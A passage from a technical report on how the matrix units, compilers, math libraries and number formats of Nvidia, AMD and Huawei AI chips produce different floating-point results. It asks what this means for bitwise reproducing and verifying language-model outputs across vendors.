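The number of bits kept in step 3 differs between generations. Suppose c is 1 and there are four products of 2⁻²⁵ each. The products add up to 2⁻²³, so the exact answer is 1 + 2⁻²³, which is the next FP32 number after 1. An H100 keeps 25 bits after the binary point, just enough to hold each product, so it gives the exact answer. An A100 keeps 24 bits and a V100 keeps 23, so all four products become zero before the addition and the result is 1.

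Block size also differs. An A100 adds eight products and c at a time, and an H100 adds sixteen products and c. A dot product of 4,096 terms therefore takes at least 512 blocks on an A100, with a truncation at the end of each, but can take as few as 256 on an H100.

### Recovering undocumented arithmetic

The vendors don't publish these rules. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021) quotes Nvidia's documentation as stating that "accumulation order, rounding and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified". (A subnormal is a number so close to zero that its significand no longer starts with 1. Some chips keep subnormals at reduced precision, and others replace them with zero.) Researchers have had to infer the rules by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers and examining the results.

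*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, is one of the most complete attempts to work out how matrix units do their arithmetic. Its first test used one input matrix with identical rows, another with identical columns, and the same starting value for every output entry. All the output entries were the same, so the unit treats every position alike, and understanding one dot product is enough to understand them all.

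To find the order of addition, researchers summed a huge number X, its negative −X, and the same tiny number y for every other term. Any y added to X is too small to change it, so only the y's added after X and −X cancel remain in the result. Dividing the result by y gives the number of those terms. Repeating this with X and −X in every pair of positions reveals the whole pattern of additions.

On an A100, for example, an instruction with sixteen products should return 8y if X and −X are both among the first eight, because the chip adds the last eight afterwards. It should return zero if X is in one half and −X is in the other. An H100 adds all sixteen together, so it should return zero wherever X and −X are.

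*Hawkeye* recovered the same structure with a different test. Its code checks every subset of the terms to find groups that can cancel among themselves without affecting the rest of the sum. On the A100's generation, the only such group was c and the first eight products, while on the H100's, c and all sixteen products formed a single group.

Researchers measure how many bits are kept after alignment by adding 1, −1 and a small number, then halving the small number until the result is zero. In *Hawkeye*'s version of this test on the A100's generation, the smallest number that gave a nonzero result was 2⁻²⁴.

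Rounding takes four sums, placed a quarter and three quarters of the way between two neighboring numbers, on both sides of zero. If u is one ULP, each rounding rule leaves its own pattern:

| Rule | 1 + 0.75u | 1 + 0.25u | −1 − 0.75u | −1 − 0.25u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest | 1 + u | 1 | −1 − u | −1 |
| Toward zero | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Down | 1 | 1 | −1 − u | −1 − u |

Khattak and Mikaitis have also turned such tests into general formulas, in *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), so nobody has to redesign them for each new number format.

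### Why crafted inputs are not enough

A crafted input can only detect a feature that researchers have thought to test for. They therefore write a software model of the matrix unit and compare its outputs with the real chip's on random inputs. When the outputs differ, someone has to work out what the model is missing, and Khattak and Mikaitis have not found a way to automate that step.

Khattak and Mikaitis rebuilt several earlier models of matrix units, ran them on 100,000 random FP16 inputs between −128 and 128, and found high error rates. Hickmann and Bradford's 2019 model of the V100 gave the wrong bits 55.4 percent of the time. A model based only on Khattak and Mikaitis's own crafted tests was wrong 22.5 percent of the time for the V100, 15.5 percent for the A100 and 13 percent for the H100. After refinement, the error rate was zero for all three.

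The crafted tests had missed a peculiarity in how tensor cores store products. On a V100 with c = 0, adding one product of 2.25 and two products of 2⁻²³ gives 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the 2.25 comes from 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 if it comes from 1 × 2.25. Floating-point numbers normally have a significand between 1 and 2, so the input 2.25 is stored as 1.125 × 2¹, with an exponent of 1. The tensor core doesn't normalize its products, so it leaves 1.5 × 1.5 as 2.25 × 2⁰, with an exponent of 0. This moves the cutoff one place to the right, which is just enough to keep the two small products. A model of the chip therefore needs both factors as input, because the same product can lead to different results.

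Other features change the result much less often. When c is zero and every product is tiny, an A100 aligns the products to an exponent of −132 even if their largest exponent is lower. Khattak and Mikaitis learned of the problem when a GitHub user reported a mismatch. Even in a test aimed at such small numbers, ignoring the −132 minimum gave wrong bits only 0.006 percent of the time.

The latest AMD design tested was the hardest to model. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, had to revise their model of it four times. A single mismatch in 1.25 million random FP16 inputs prompted the final revision, after which the model matched the chip on 10 million inputs in each 16-bit format.

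They also calculate what a clean run proves. If n random tests produce no mismatch, the true mismatch rate p is very likely small:

p < ln(1/ε) / n

Here ε is the chance that the bound is wrong. For 10 million tests and an ε of one in a million, p is below about 1.4 in a million, as long as real inputs resemble the random ones. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 8.6 billion blocks of eight products, so even a rate just under this bound would allow about 12,000 wrong blocks in one multiplication.

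Better evidence comes from full-size tests and from independent groups reaching the same rules. *Hawkeye*'s simulators reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on Nvidia GPUs without an error. Xie and colleagues tested every instruction on more than a million sets of random matrices and found no differences except in the unused bits inside NaN, the code for an undefined result. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that truncation makes tensor cores simple enough that few features are likely to remain undetected. Their argument is weaker for AMD, whose rounding is more complicated.

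### The rules chip by chip

*MMA-Sim* reproduces the matrix instructions of Nvidia and AMD chips with nine algorithms. According to its tables and list of test machines, it covers nine chip architectures, seven from Nvidia and two from AMD, although its abstract gives the total as ten. Khattak and Mikaitis model eleven Nvidia GPUs, and their later work with Graziani adds three generations of AMD's CDNA data-center line. The rules below are for instructions that produce FP32 results.

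| Chip | Input format | Products per block | Bits kept after the binary point | Final rounding | Subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | FP16 | 4 | 23 | toward zero | kept |
| Nvidia A100 | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 | toward zero | kept |
| Nvidia L40S | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 | toward zero | kept |
| Nvidia L40S | FP8 | 16 | 13 | toward zero | kept |
| Nvidia H100 | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 | toward zero | kept |
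| Nvidia H100 | FP8 | 32 | 13 | toward zero | kept |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 | toward zero | kept |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | FP8 | 32 | 25 | toward zero | kept |
| AMD MI100 (CDNA 1) | FP16 | 4 | all | to nearest | kept |
| AMD MI100 (CDNA 1) | BF16 | 2 | all | to nearest | kept |
| AMD MI250 (CDNA 2) | FP16, BF16 | 4, added in pairs | rounds to FP32 at each addition | to nearest | replaced with zero |
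| AMD MI300X (CDNA 3) | FP16, BF16 | 8, then c | 24 | to nearest | kept |
| AMD MI300X (CDNA 3) | FP8 | 16, in two sets of 8, then c | 24 | to nearest | kept |

Nvidia has kept one basic design since 2017 and mostly made it wider. For FP16 and BF16, the A100 and the L40S behave identically, and so do the H100 and the B200. The FP8 units of the L40S and the H100 keep only 13 bits. According to Xie and colleagues, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that this low precision made its training on the H100's generation noticeably less accurate. Nvidia raised the figure to 25 bits in Blackwell. Blackwell's instructions for 4-bit numbers use a different algorithm. They add the products exactly in groups of sixteen, multiply each group's sum by its scale factors, and keep 35 bits when adding the groups.

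AMD changed the design in every generation. CDNA 1 adds each block exactly and rounds once at the end. CDNA 2 uses ordinary FP32 addition: it sums the first two products, then the next two, then the two subtotals, and finally adds c. It rounds to nearest at each step, as IEEE 754 requires, but replaces subnormals with zero, which the standard does not allow by default. In FP16 this affects every input smaller than about 0.00006. PyTorch's developers reported that FP16 training could fail on these chips because the gradients used to correct a model's weights are often that small. CDNA 3 keeps subnormals again.

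CDNA 3 resembles Nvidia's design more closely, but it sums the products first and then adds c. If c has the larger exponent, the chip shifts the sum of the products and keeps 32 bits after the binary point. If the products have the larger exponent, it shifts c and keeps 24 bits. In both cases it rounds down, toward minus infinity, so negative numbers round away from zero. When c has the larger exponent, the chip also rounds the total down to 31 bits before the final rounding to nearest.

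Rounding down can cause large errors. Xie and colleagues give the example of 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 + c, where c is −0.000001. The products cancel, so the answer should be −0.000001. But the products still set the scale for the alignment, and the smallest step at that scale is 0.25, so CDNA 3 rounds c down and returns −0.25. A chip that rounded toward zero would return 0. AMD's FP8 instructions on the same chip include an extra check that prevents this error.

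The *MMA-Sim* paper gives 31 bits for CDNA 3, but Khattak and colleagues found 32 bits followed by a second rounding. The simplest test suggests 31, and only further tests separate the two steps. *MMA-Sim*'s program already behaved as Khattak and colleagues describe, so its code is a better guide than the paper for reproducing the arithmetic.

Different instructions on the same chip can use different arithmetic. On an H100, one FP8 instruction uses the dedicated FP8 circuit, which keeps 13 bits. Another converts the same numbers to FP16, sends them through the FP16 circuit, adds c at the end, and rounds to nearest. CDNA 2 has older BF16 instructions that group two products and newer ones that group four. Two parties who want the same bits therefore have to specify the instruction as well as the chip.

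### Two sums that divide the vendors

The chips can produce different results even when a block has only one nonzero product. Let the inputs be FP16 and c = 1. The next FP32 number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and the midpoint between them is 1 + 2⁻²⁴.

Suppose first that the product is 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, which is 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵. The exact sum lies three quarters of the way from 1 to 1 + 2⁻²³.

- An A100 keeps 24 bits, so it drops the 2⁻²⁵ and is left with 1 + 2⁻²⁴. Cutting the fraction to 23 bits gives 1.
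- An H100 keeps 25 bits, so both parts of the product survive the alignment. It then cuts the fraction to 23 bits and also gives 1.
- All three AMD designs hold the sum precisely enough to see that it is past the halfway point, and they round to nearest, which gives 1 + 2⁻²³.

If the product is instead 2⁻²⁴ × (1 + 2⁻⁸), or 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻³², the exact sum is just past halfway between 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³. The Nvidia chips still truncate it to 1. CDNA 1 has the exact sum and correctly rounds it up to 1 + 2⁻²³. CDNA 2 gets the same result because it performs a standard FP32 addition. On CDNA 3, the product fits into the 32 bits kept during alignment, but rounding the total down to 31 bits removes the 2⁻³². This leaves exactly 1 + 2⁻²⁴, a tie that rounds to 1.

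CDNA 3 also treats positive and negative numbers differently. If c and the product are both negative, rounding down slightly increases the total's magnitude instead of reducing it. This puts the total past the halfway point, so the result is −(1 + 2⁻²³).

| Chip | 1 + 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ | 1 + 2⁻²⁴(1 + 2⁻⁸) | −1 − 2⁻²⁴(1 + 2⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, A100, H100, B200 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AMD CDNA 1 and CDNA 2 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ | −(1 + 2⁻²³) |
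| AMD CDNA 3 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 | −(1 + 2⁻²³) |

Each disagreement is a single ULP in FP32, about 0.00000012, but it can recur at every block of a long dot product. Truncation errors always go in the same direction, while errors from rounding to nearest tend to cancel. Khattak and colleagues simulated matrix multiplications that build high-precision results out of FP16 or BF16 pieces. The B200's error was consistently larger than the AMD chips' error, and it grew with the length of the dot products.

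Disagreements should be less common in BF16 than in FP16, because a BF16 product has at most 16 bits, so it has fewer bits to lose when it is shifted. In a signal-processing calculation that Khattak and colleagues simulated, CDNA 1 and CDNA 3 gave almost identical BF16 results despite their different designs, but the small difference would still have caused a hash comparison to fail.

### Can software make the results agree?

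Khattak and colleagues conclude that reproducing small matrix results across devices "cannot be achieved by software control". This seems right for FP16 and BF16 instructions with arbitrary inputs. Reordering the additions can't help in the examples above, where there is only one product to add. Software can copy some of another chip's behavior, for example by giving an H100 eight products and eight zeros at a time so that it groups its additions as an A100 does. But the H100 keeps 25 bits and the A100 keeps 24, so adding four products of 2⁻²⁵ to 1 still gives different answers on the two chips. In the published models, only Nvidia's FP64 instructions offer a choice of rounding rule.

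The claim is too broad, though. Some chips already agree, such as the H100 and the B200 in 16-bit formats, and chips from different vendors should also agree in some cases.

FP64 is one of them. Xie and colleagues model the FP64 matrix instructions of both vendors with the same algorithm, a chain of fused multiply-adds. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two, and IEEE 754 fixes its result. Both vendors' instructions start from c and add the products one by one:

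((c + a₁b₁) + a₂b₂) + a₃b₃ + …

If the software supplies the products in the same order, an A100 or H100 should therefore give the same FP64 bits as an MI250X or MI300X. This is an inference from the models, since neither group reports comparing the two vendors' FP64 results directly. Matching results would also have limited practical value, because FP64 takes four times as much memory per number as BF16 and is much slower.

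AMD's FP32 matrix instructions use the same chain. Nvidia's tensor cores have no direct equivalent, because the nearest format, TF32, cuts each input's fraction to 10 bits. An Nvidia GPU could run the chain on its ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the standard.

The claim also does not apply to sums that never need rounding. If the inputs are small whole numbers and no total reaches 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), every FP16 and BF16 unit in the table gives the exact answer, because no bits fall outside the window.

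### Chips without a published description

Neither *MMA-Sim* nor the work by Khattak and colleagues models CDNA 4, AMD's newest design. Khattak and colleagues list the number formats it supports, but they had no access to the hardware. AMD's record, unlike Nvidia's, gives no reason to expect a new generation to behave much like the last one, so CDNA 4 needs its own tests. *MMA-Sim*, *Hawkeye* and the work by Khattak and colleagues all leave out the MXU in Google's TPUs.

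Published accounts of Huawei's Cube unit cover its size, speed and formats, but none appears to give a bit-level description. *NeutronSparse* (Ai, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that multiplies two 16 by 16 FP16 matrices in each clock cycle. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) lists FP16, BF16, FP32 and two integer formats among those the Ascend 910B's Cube unit supports. The older 910A has no FP32 matrix unit, and *SGEMM-cube* (2025) presents a way to approximate FP32 multiplication on it with FP16 operations.

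Each output of the Cube unit's 16 by 16 multiplication is a sum of sixteen products, so the unit may add all sixteen at once, as an H100 does, or add them in smaller groups within the same cycle. For 4-bit numbers, *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that each processing element can compute a 64-term dot product at once. These details don't establish how many bits the unit keeps, how it rounds, when it adds c or how it handles subnormals, and a wrong assumption about any of these could change the result.

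The methods that worked on Nvidia and AMD chips should also work on an Ascend, since they require only a machine that can run the chip's matrix instructions, without help from the manufacturer. *Hawkeye* predicts that its tests will carry over to other vendors but does not try them there. For researchers subject to US rules, the BIS guidance that tolerates obtaining an Ascend 910 solely to analyse it may leave room for such work. The model of AMD's CDNA 3 took four revisions with the hardware at hand, so a reliable model of the Ascend's Cube unit would probably also require extended access to the chip.

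## Compilers, math libraries and number formats

Two chips with identical matrix units can still give different results. The A100 and the L40S treat 16-bit inputs the same way in their matrix units, and both follow the standard in ordinary FP32 arithmetic. But when Cooper and colleagues ran their seven FP32 multiplications through Nvidia's library, these two GPUs gave different results on all seven. The A100 and the H100 differed on four, and the L40S and the H100 on five. Where a pair's results matched, the library had happened to use the same kernel on both GPUs.

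### Kernel choice

A matrix multiplication kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the chip's cores, which computes the tile's dot products a slice at a time. When there are too few tiles to keep every core busy, as often happens when a model generates text for a few users, the kernel may also split each dot product across several cores. For example, four cores might each add up 1,024 terms of a 4,096-term sum, and a final step then adds the four subtotals. This technique, called split-K, groups the additions differently from an unsplit sum and so rounds differently.

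The best way to split the work depends partly on the number of cores. An A100 has 108, an H100 132, a B200 148 and AMD's MI350X 256. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how Nvidia's library matches kernels to matrix shapes, and had to catalog its choices shape by shape. The library's choices also change with the software version. On A100s, upgrading Nvidia's CUDA toolkit from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a 7-billion-parameter model's intermediate numbers by 1 to 5 percent, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 didn't change them.

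Some software autotunes, meaning it picks kernels by timing them on the local chip. The convolution software in the image classifier tests did this. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search over the same candidates on their three GPUs, and it chose the same kernel settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the chosen settings for 1 of the 9 shapes because of timing noise.

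*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes Origami, a formula that Meta and AMD engineers use on AMD GPUs to predict the best tile size instead of finding it by timing. The prediction takes microseconds and isn't affected by timing noise, but it depends on the chip's caches and core count, so Origami could easily give a different tile size for another chip.

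Even short sums can differ between vendors, because their chips may add the numbers in a different order. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and AMD's data-center GPUs run them in groups of 64. A common way to add 64 numbers is to fold the list in half repeatedly. One AMD group can start by adding the 1st number to the 33rd. Two Nvidia groups would each fold their own 32 numbers, starting by adding the 1st of them to the 17th, and then combine their totals.

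### Atomic additions

With atomic additions, the order of addition depends on which threads finish first. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) summed 100 lists of a million FP64 numbers 10,000 times each on Nvidia's V100 and GH200 and AMD's MI250X, using atomic additions to combine the subtotals. The error distributions had similar shapes on all three GPUs but different centers and widths. When they instead added every number directly to the total with atomic additions, which they tried only on Nvidia GPUs, the errors no longer followed a bell curve. A tolerance check that assumes rounding differences follow a bell curve may therefore set the wrong threshold.

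Atomics are probably the easiest source of difference to remove. Each group of threads can write its subtotal to a separate slot, and one group can then add the slots in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company's language models, describes this solution for training, where atomic additions are more common than in inference. Removing atomics need not slow a kernel down. They were a bottleneck on the MI350X, and some of Meta's custom kernels ran up to four times as fast after engineers replaced the atomics with a tree of additions. A fixed order makes each chip's own results repeatable, but for two chips to match each other, they also need to use the same number of slots and the same order.

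### What compilers change

A compiler translates a kernel's source code into instructions for a particular chip, and it can change the arithmetic. Most often, it merges a multiplication and an addition into a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, in FP32, let a and b both be 1 + 2⁻¹², and let c be −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact product of a and b is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. Under the default rounding mode, separate operations round this product to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, so adding c gives 0, while a fused multiply-add gives 2⁻²⁴.

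- With separate instructions, the chip rounds the product to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, and adding c gives 0.
- With a fused multiply-add, the 2⁻²⁴ survives until the addition, and the result is 2⁻²⁴.

Both results are correct under the standard, because the two programs perform different operations. Even two compilers that both fuse can produce different results for an expression such as a × b + c × d, because either product can be fused with the addition. The compiler's choice isn't always visible in the source code. Cankaya found that Nvidia's compiler had fused a multiplication in one function of FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, with an addition in another. The compiler had also replaced a division with multiplication by a rounded reciprocal in the code that normalizes each layer's input.

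Software also determines when intermediate results are rounded to 16 bits. If two steps run as separate kernels, the first usually writes its result to memory in BF16, and the second starts from the rounded number. A single kernel that does both steps can keep the intermediate result in FP32.

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and in 2025 it ran into a precision mismatch on the TPUs. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025), the model computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler was allowed to carry out some steps in FP32. Two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token therefore ran at different precision, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration. A related compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ (2025). It overlapped with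 two other faults, and engineers struggled to find the causes because the bugs produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

In *Testing GPU Numerics*, Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024) ran thousands of short, randomly generated programs on an Nvidia V100 and an AMD MI250X to measure how much compilers and math libraries affect results. With FP32 arithmetic and no compiler optimization, 45 of 15,760 comparisons gave different results. Standard optimization raised the number to 90. With "fast math", an option that lets the compiler break the floating-point standard's rules for speed, 13,877 comparisons (88 percent) differed. The rate for a real model should be far lower, because the tests used many extreme values that would rarely occur in a language model and the two vendors' fast-math options are not equivalent. Turning fast math off is still an obvious first step toward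 reproducibility. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company's kernels have it off by default and remain competitive in speed.

### Exponentials, square roots and sines

Language models use exponentials to turn attention scores into weights, and many use sines and cosines to encode each token's position. IEEE 754 fixes the results of the division and square root used in normalization, but not those of exponentials, sines and cosines. Each vendor's library has its own approximations of these three functions, which can change between versions. Cankaya found that the sines and cosines on Nvidia GPUs differ slightly from those of a standard CPU library.

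Chips also have fast circuits that depart from the standard even where it specifies the exact result. On Nvidia GPUs, the fast reciprocal and reciprocal square root, like the fast exponential, can be up to 2 ULP away from the correctly rounded result. The error is always the same for a given input, so it doesn't affect determinism, but there is no reason to expect another vendor's circuit to produce the same errors.

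Exact functions can also give different results on different chips. In one of Zahid and colleagues' tests, the program rounded 1.6 × 10⁻¹²⁵ up to a whole number. The AMD GPU returned the correct answer, 1, but the Nvidia GPU returned 0. The program then divided by the result, so it ended with infinity on the Nvidia GPU and an ordinary small number on the AMD GPU.

Future models could avoid some of these functions. *DeepSeek-V4* proposes replacing the activation function in each feed-forward layer with one that needs no exponential or division. The purpose is speed, but the change would also remove two operations that vendors would otherwise have to match in those layers. Attention would still need exponentials.

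### Subnormals

Vendors and compiler settings also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero. In FP32, nonzero numbers with magnitude below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ are subnormal, and some chips replace them with zero. For example, if one token's attention score is 90 below the highest, its weight before normalization is e⁻⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which these chips store as 0. The difference rarely affects the total, because the highest-scoring token contributes 1 and rounding removes anything so small.

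The treatment of subnormal numbers matters more for formats with a narrow range, as the FP16 training problems on AMD's CDNA 2 showed. Compiler settings can have a similar effect outside the matrix unit. In 5,369 of the fast-math comparisons by Zahid and colleagues, one GPU returned zero and the other returned a nonzero number. This never happened in FP32 without fast math. Nvidia's fast-math option replaces FP32 subnormals with zero, which probably explains many of these cases.

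### Random number generators

The same generator and seed can produce different random numbers on chips with different numbers of cores. A GPU typically divides a large array of random numbers among threads, each with its own stream, and the number of threads may depend on the number of cores.

This effect is strong enough to identify hardware. Training starts from random weights, and faint traces of them survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, matched such traces to chips by their core counts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched Nvidia chips with 148 cores and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched chips with 152, although both are from the Blackwell generation. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

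Specially configured AMD hardware was the only other explanation the investigation found for the Blackwell matches. This suggests that an AMD GPU can produce the same random draws as an Nvidia GPU if the software divides the work the same way. With a counter-based generator, the draws don't depend on how the work is divided.

### Sums across several chips

Large models don't fit on one chip. Under pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next, which adds no new arithmetic. Cankaya ran a model this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical bits. Under tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer, and each may compute only part of a dot product. The chips then add their subtotals over the network.

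Suppose four chips hold the subtotals 256, 1, 1 and 1, and every addition rounds to BF16. In a ring, each chip adds its number to the running total and passes it on, so the total stays at 256. In a tree, the chips first add in pairs, which gives 256 and 2, and those add to 258.

The result depends on the number of chips as well as the pattern of additions, and the most suitable number varies with the hardware. An MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory and a B200 has 180, so a model with 500 gigabytes of weights could fit on two MI350Xs but would need at least three B200s. The fastest pattern of additions may also differ, because B200s communicate through a central switch while MI350Xs connect directly to one another.

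For some sums during training, *DeepSeek-V4* has each chip collect the other chips' contributions in BF16 and add them locally in FP32, instead of using a ring or tree. DeepSeek did this to limit rounding errors, but it also makes the order of addition easier to fix. However, the chips round their contributions to BF16 partly at random, so a rerun would also need the same random draws to match.

### Batch-invariant kernels

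An ordinary kernel might split a dot product into four parts for a single request and leave it whole for a batch of 64. A batch-invariant kernel must use the same grouping for every batch size, even where another would be faster. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab reduce matrix multiplication speed by about 20 percent.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports much lower overhead. DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own and stopped using split-K in most cases. It says that other optimizations match or exceed split-K's speed in most major cases. It also wrote two attention kernels. The first handles each text on a single core, which is efficient when there are enough texts to keep all the cores busy. The second spreads a text over several cores when only a few texts remain, but adds in the same order as the first. DeepSeek describes the overhead for attention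 during text generation as negligible.

On a busy server, the batch size varies, and the software may also process a long prompt in chunks or reuse stored attention data from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, on a single Nvidia H200. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical logits in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic setup had mismatches in each kind of test.

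One of those tests compared the logits a model produced while writing an answer one token at a time with the logits it produced when fed the finished text. A verifier who uses teacher forcing makes the same comparison. With Gemma in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the logits matched at only 5 of 384 positions with one attention kernel and at 192 with another. An honest prover could therefore fail a bitwise check even if both sides used the same GPU model and the same "deterministic" software.

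Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, and used machine-checked proofs to show that scheduling and stored data cannot change a request's logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

Neither determinism on one platform nor batch invariance makes outputs match across vendors. *Vosti* defines determinism only for runs on the same platform, and batch-invariant kernels generally use their chip's own matrix instructions and fast exponentials. Batch invariance also has a drawback for verification, because the output no longer contains any evidence of how many requests ran together.

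### Incompatible number formats

Two chips can do the same arithmetic only if they interpret the stored bits the same way. AMD's CDNA 3 and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware standards, define FP8 differently. Both versions of E4M3 have the same number of sign, exponent and fraction bits, but CDNA 3 reads the exponent as one lower, so the byte 00111000 represents 1 in the Open Compute version and 0.5 on CDNA 3. The largest number is 448 in the Open Compute version and 240 on CDNA 3, where the Open Compute byte for negative zero means "undefined".

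Software can convert stored FP8 weights exactly by changing any negative zeros to ordinary zeros, keeping all other bytes, and doubling the weights' scale factor. It also has to adjust the scale wherever it rounds numbers to FP8 while the model is running. CDNA 4 uses the Open Compute version of FP8, so this mismatch should fade as older chips go out of use.

The 4-bit formats are harder to reconcile. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so each format groups numbers into blocks and stores a shared scale for each block.

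| Format | Main backer | Numbers per block | Scale | Bits per number, with block scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | Open Compute Project | 32 | a power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | Nvidia | 16 | an FP8 number, plus one FP32 scale for the whole tensor | 4.5 |
| HiFloat4 | Huawei | 64 | an 8-bit number, refined by 24 one-bit exponents | 4.5 |

Before scaling, MXFP4 and NVFP4 numbers have the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. HiFloat4's eight magnitudes are evenly spaced, and each group of four neighboring numbers shares all its scales, so the largest number in a group can be at most seven times the smallest nonzero one. In NVFP4 it can be twelve times as large (6 versus 0.5). Some NVFP4 weights therefore have no exact HiFloat4 equivalent, and converting them would change the model.

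A chip that doesn't natively support a 4-bit format can decode the numbers and compute in BF16. The Huawei paper *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* used this method for all three formats, because no Ascend chip could run HiFloat4 or MXFP4 directly. This preserves the values but loses the speed of 4-bit arithmetic, and the sums may round differently from those in a native 4-bit circuit.

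Formats with more bits can also lack a counterpart on another vendor's chip. The B200 supports TF32, Nvidia's shortened form of FP32, but the MI350X has to emulate it. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason the MI350X lags behind in matrix multiplication.

### One model on different vendors' systems

Companies that run the same kind of model on several vendors' chips usually aim for equal quality and speed. Zhang and colleagues describe how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. Direct ports were slow, so the engineers used larger batches to take advantage of the extra memory, changed how they divided the models among chips, and had AI agents tune the kernels for AMD hardware. Training ran up to 1.5 times as fast as the direct port, and average speed reached 101 percent of the B200's. Many of these changes alter the order or grouping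 of additions, so a company that needed bitwise identical results on both chips would have to give up at least some of them.

Getting a large model to run correctly at all on Huawei chips can take considerable work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on sixteen Ascend 910s. The vendor's version of vLLM needed twelve patches, and Yu had to turn off several features that would have made it faster. One bug appeared only when the model's layers were split between two groups of chips. It made several separate streams of numbers identical partway through the model and corrupted the output without any error message.

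After the repairs, the version that handles images scored 48.0 and 57.8 percent on two sets of image questions, matching or exceeding its reference scores. This is good evidence that the model worked properly, but many outputs with different bits could produce the same scores. If a verifier had rerun a prover's work on this system before the repairs, the mismatch would have looked like cheating.

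### A checklist for two vendors

Cankaya recommends recording the chip model, the exact weights, the way the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size so that results from an Nvidia system can be reproduced. Reproducing them on another vendor's chip would require specifying what each software library does, not just its version, because that chip can't run the same library.

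| Item | What has to be the same on both sides |
|---|---|
| Input | Every token, including text that a template inserts, such as the date |
| Weights | Every value, with its number format and scale factors |
| Shape of each pass | Batch size, prompt chunks and use of stored attention data, unless the kernels give the same bits in every case |
| Matrix multiplication | Block size, bits kept and rounding, unless both sides use only operations that the standard fixes |
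| Order of sums | Tile and slice sizes, splits and the order of subtotals, with no atomic additions |
| Compiled code | Which multiplications and additions are fused, with no fast math or unrequested extra precision |
| Rounding between steps | Every point where a result drops to a shorter format, and the rounding rule |
| Elementary functions | The same algorithm or table for exponentials, sines, cosines and fast reciprocals |
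| Special values | Whether subnormals are kept, and which bits represent an undefined result |
| Work across chips | The number of parts in each shared sum and the order of combining them |
| Random draws | The generator, the seed and the rule that assigns draws to positions |

Cankaya found that number format and precision had the largest effect on the output, followed by the attention kernel and then the chip model. This ranking is useful for finding the cause of a mismatch, but a difference in any one of these factors can be enough to change the output's hash.

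## Running one fixed sequence of standard operations on every chip

Most of the items on that checklist exist because each chip uses the sequence of operations that is fastest for it. Two parties can avoid many of them by agreeing on a slower sequence that every chip can run. IEEE 754 specifies every bit of the result of a single addition, multiplication or fused multiply-add. If two chips start with the same numbers and perform the same sequence of these operations, their first results match, so each later operation also has matching inputs and results, through to the end of the model.

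For a dot product, the agreed sequence could be to start with s = 0 and repeat one fused multiply-add for each pair of numbers, in order:

s ← s + aₖbₖ

The chip can still do a lot of work in parallel. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 16.8 million independent dot products. A chip can spread them over any number of cores and finish them in any order, as long as the additions inside each one follow the agreed sequence.

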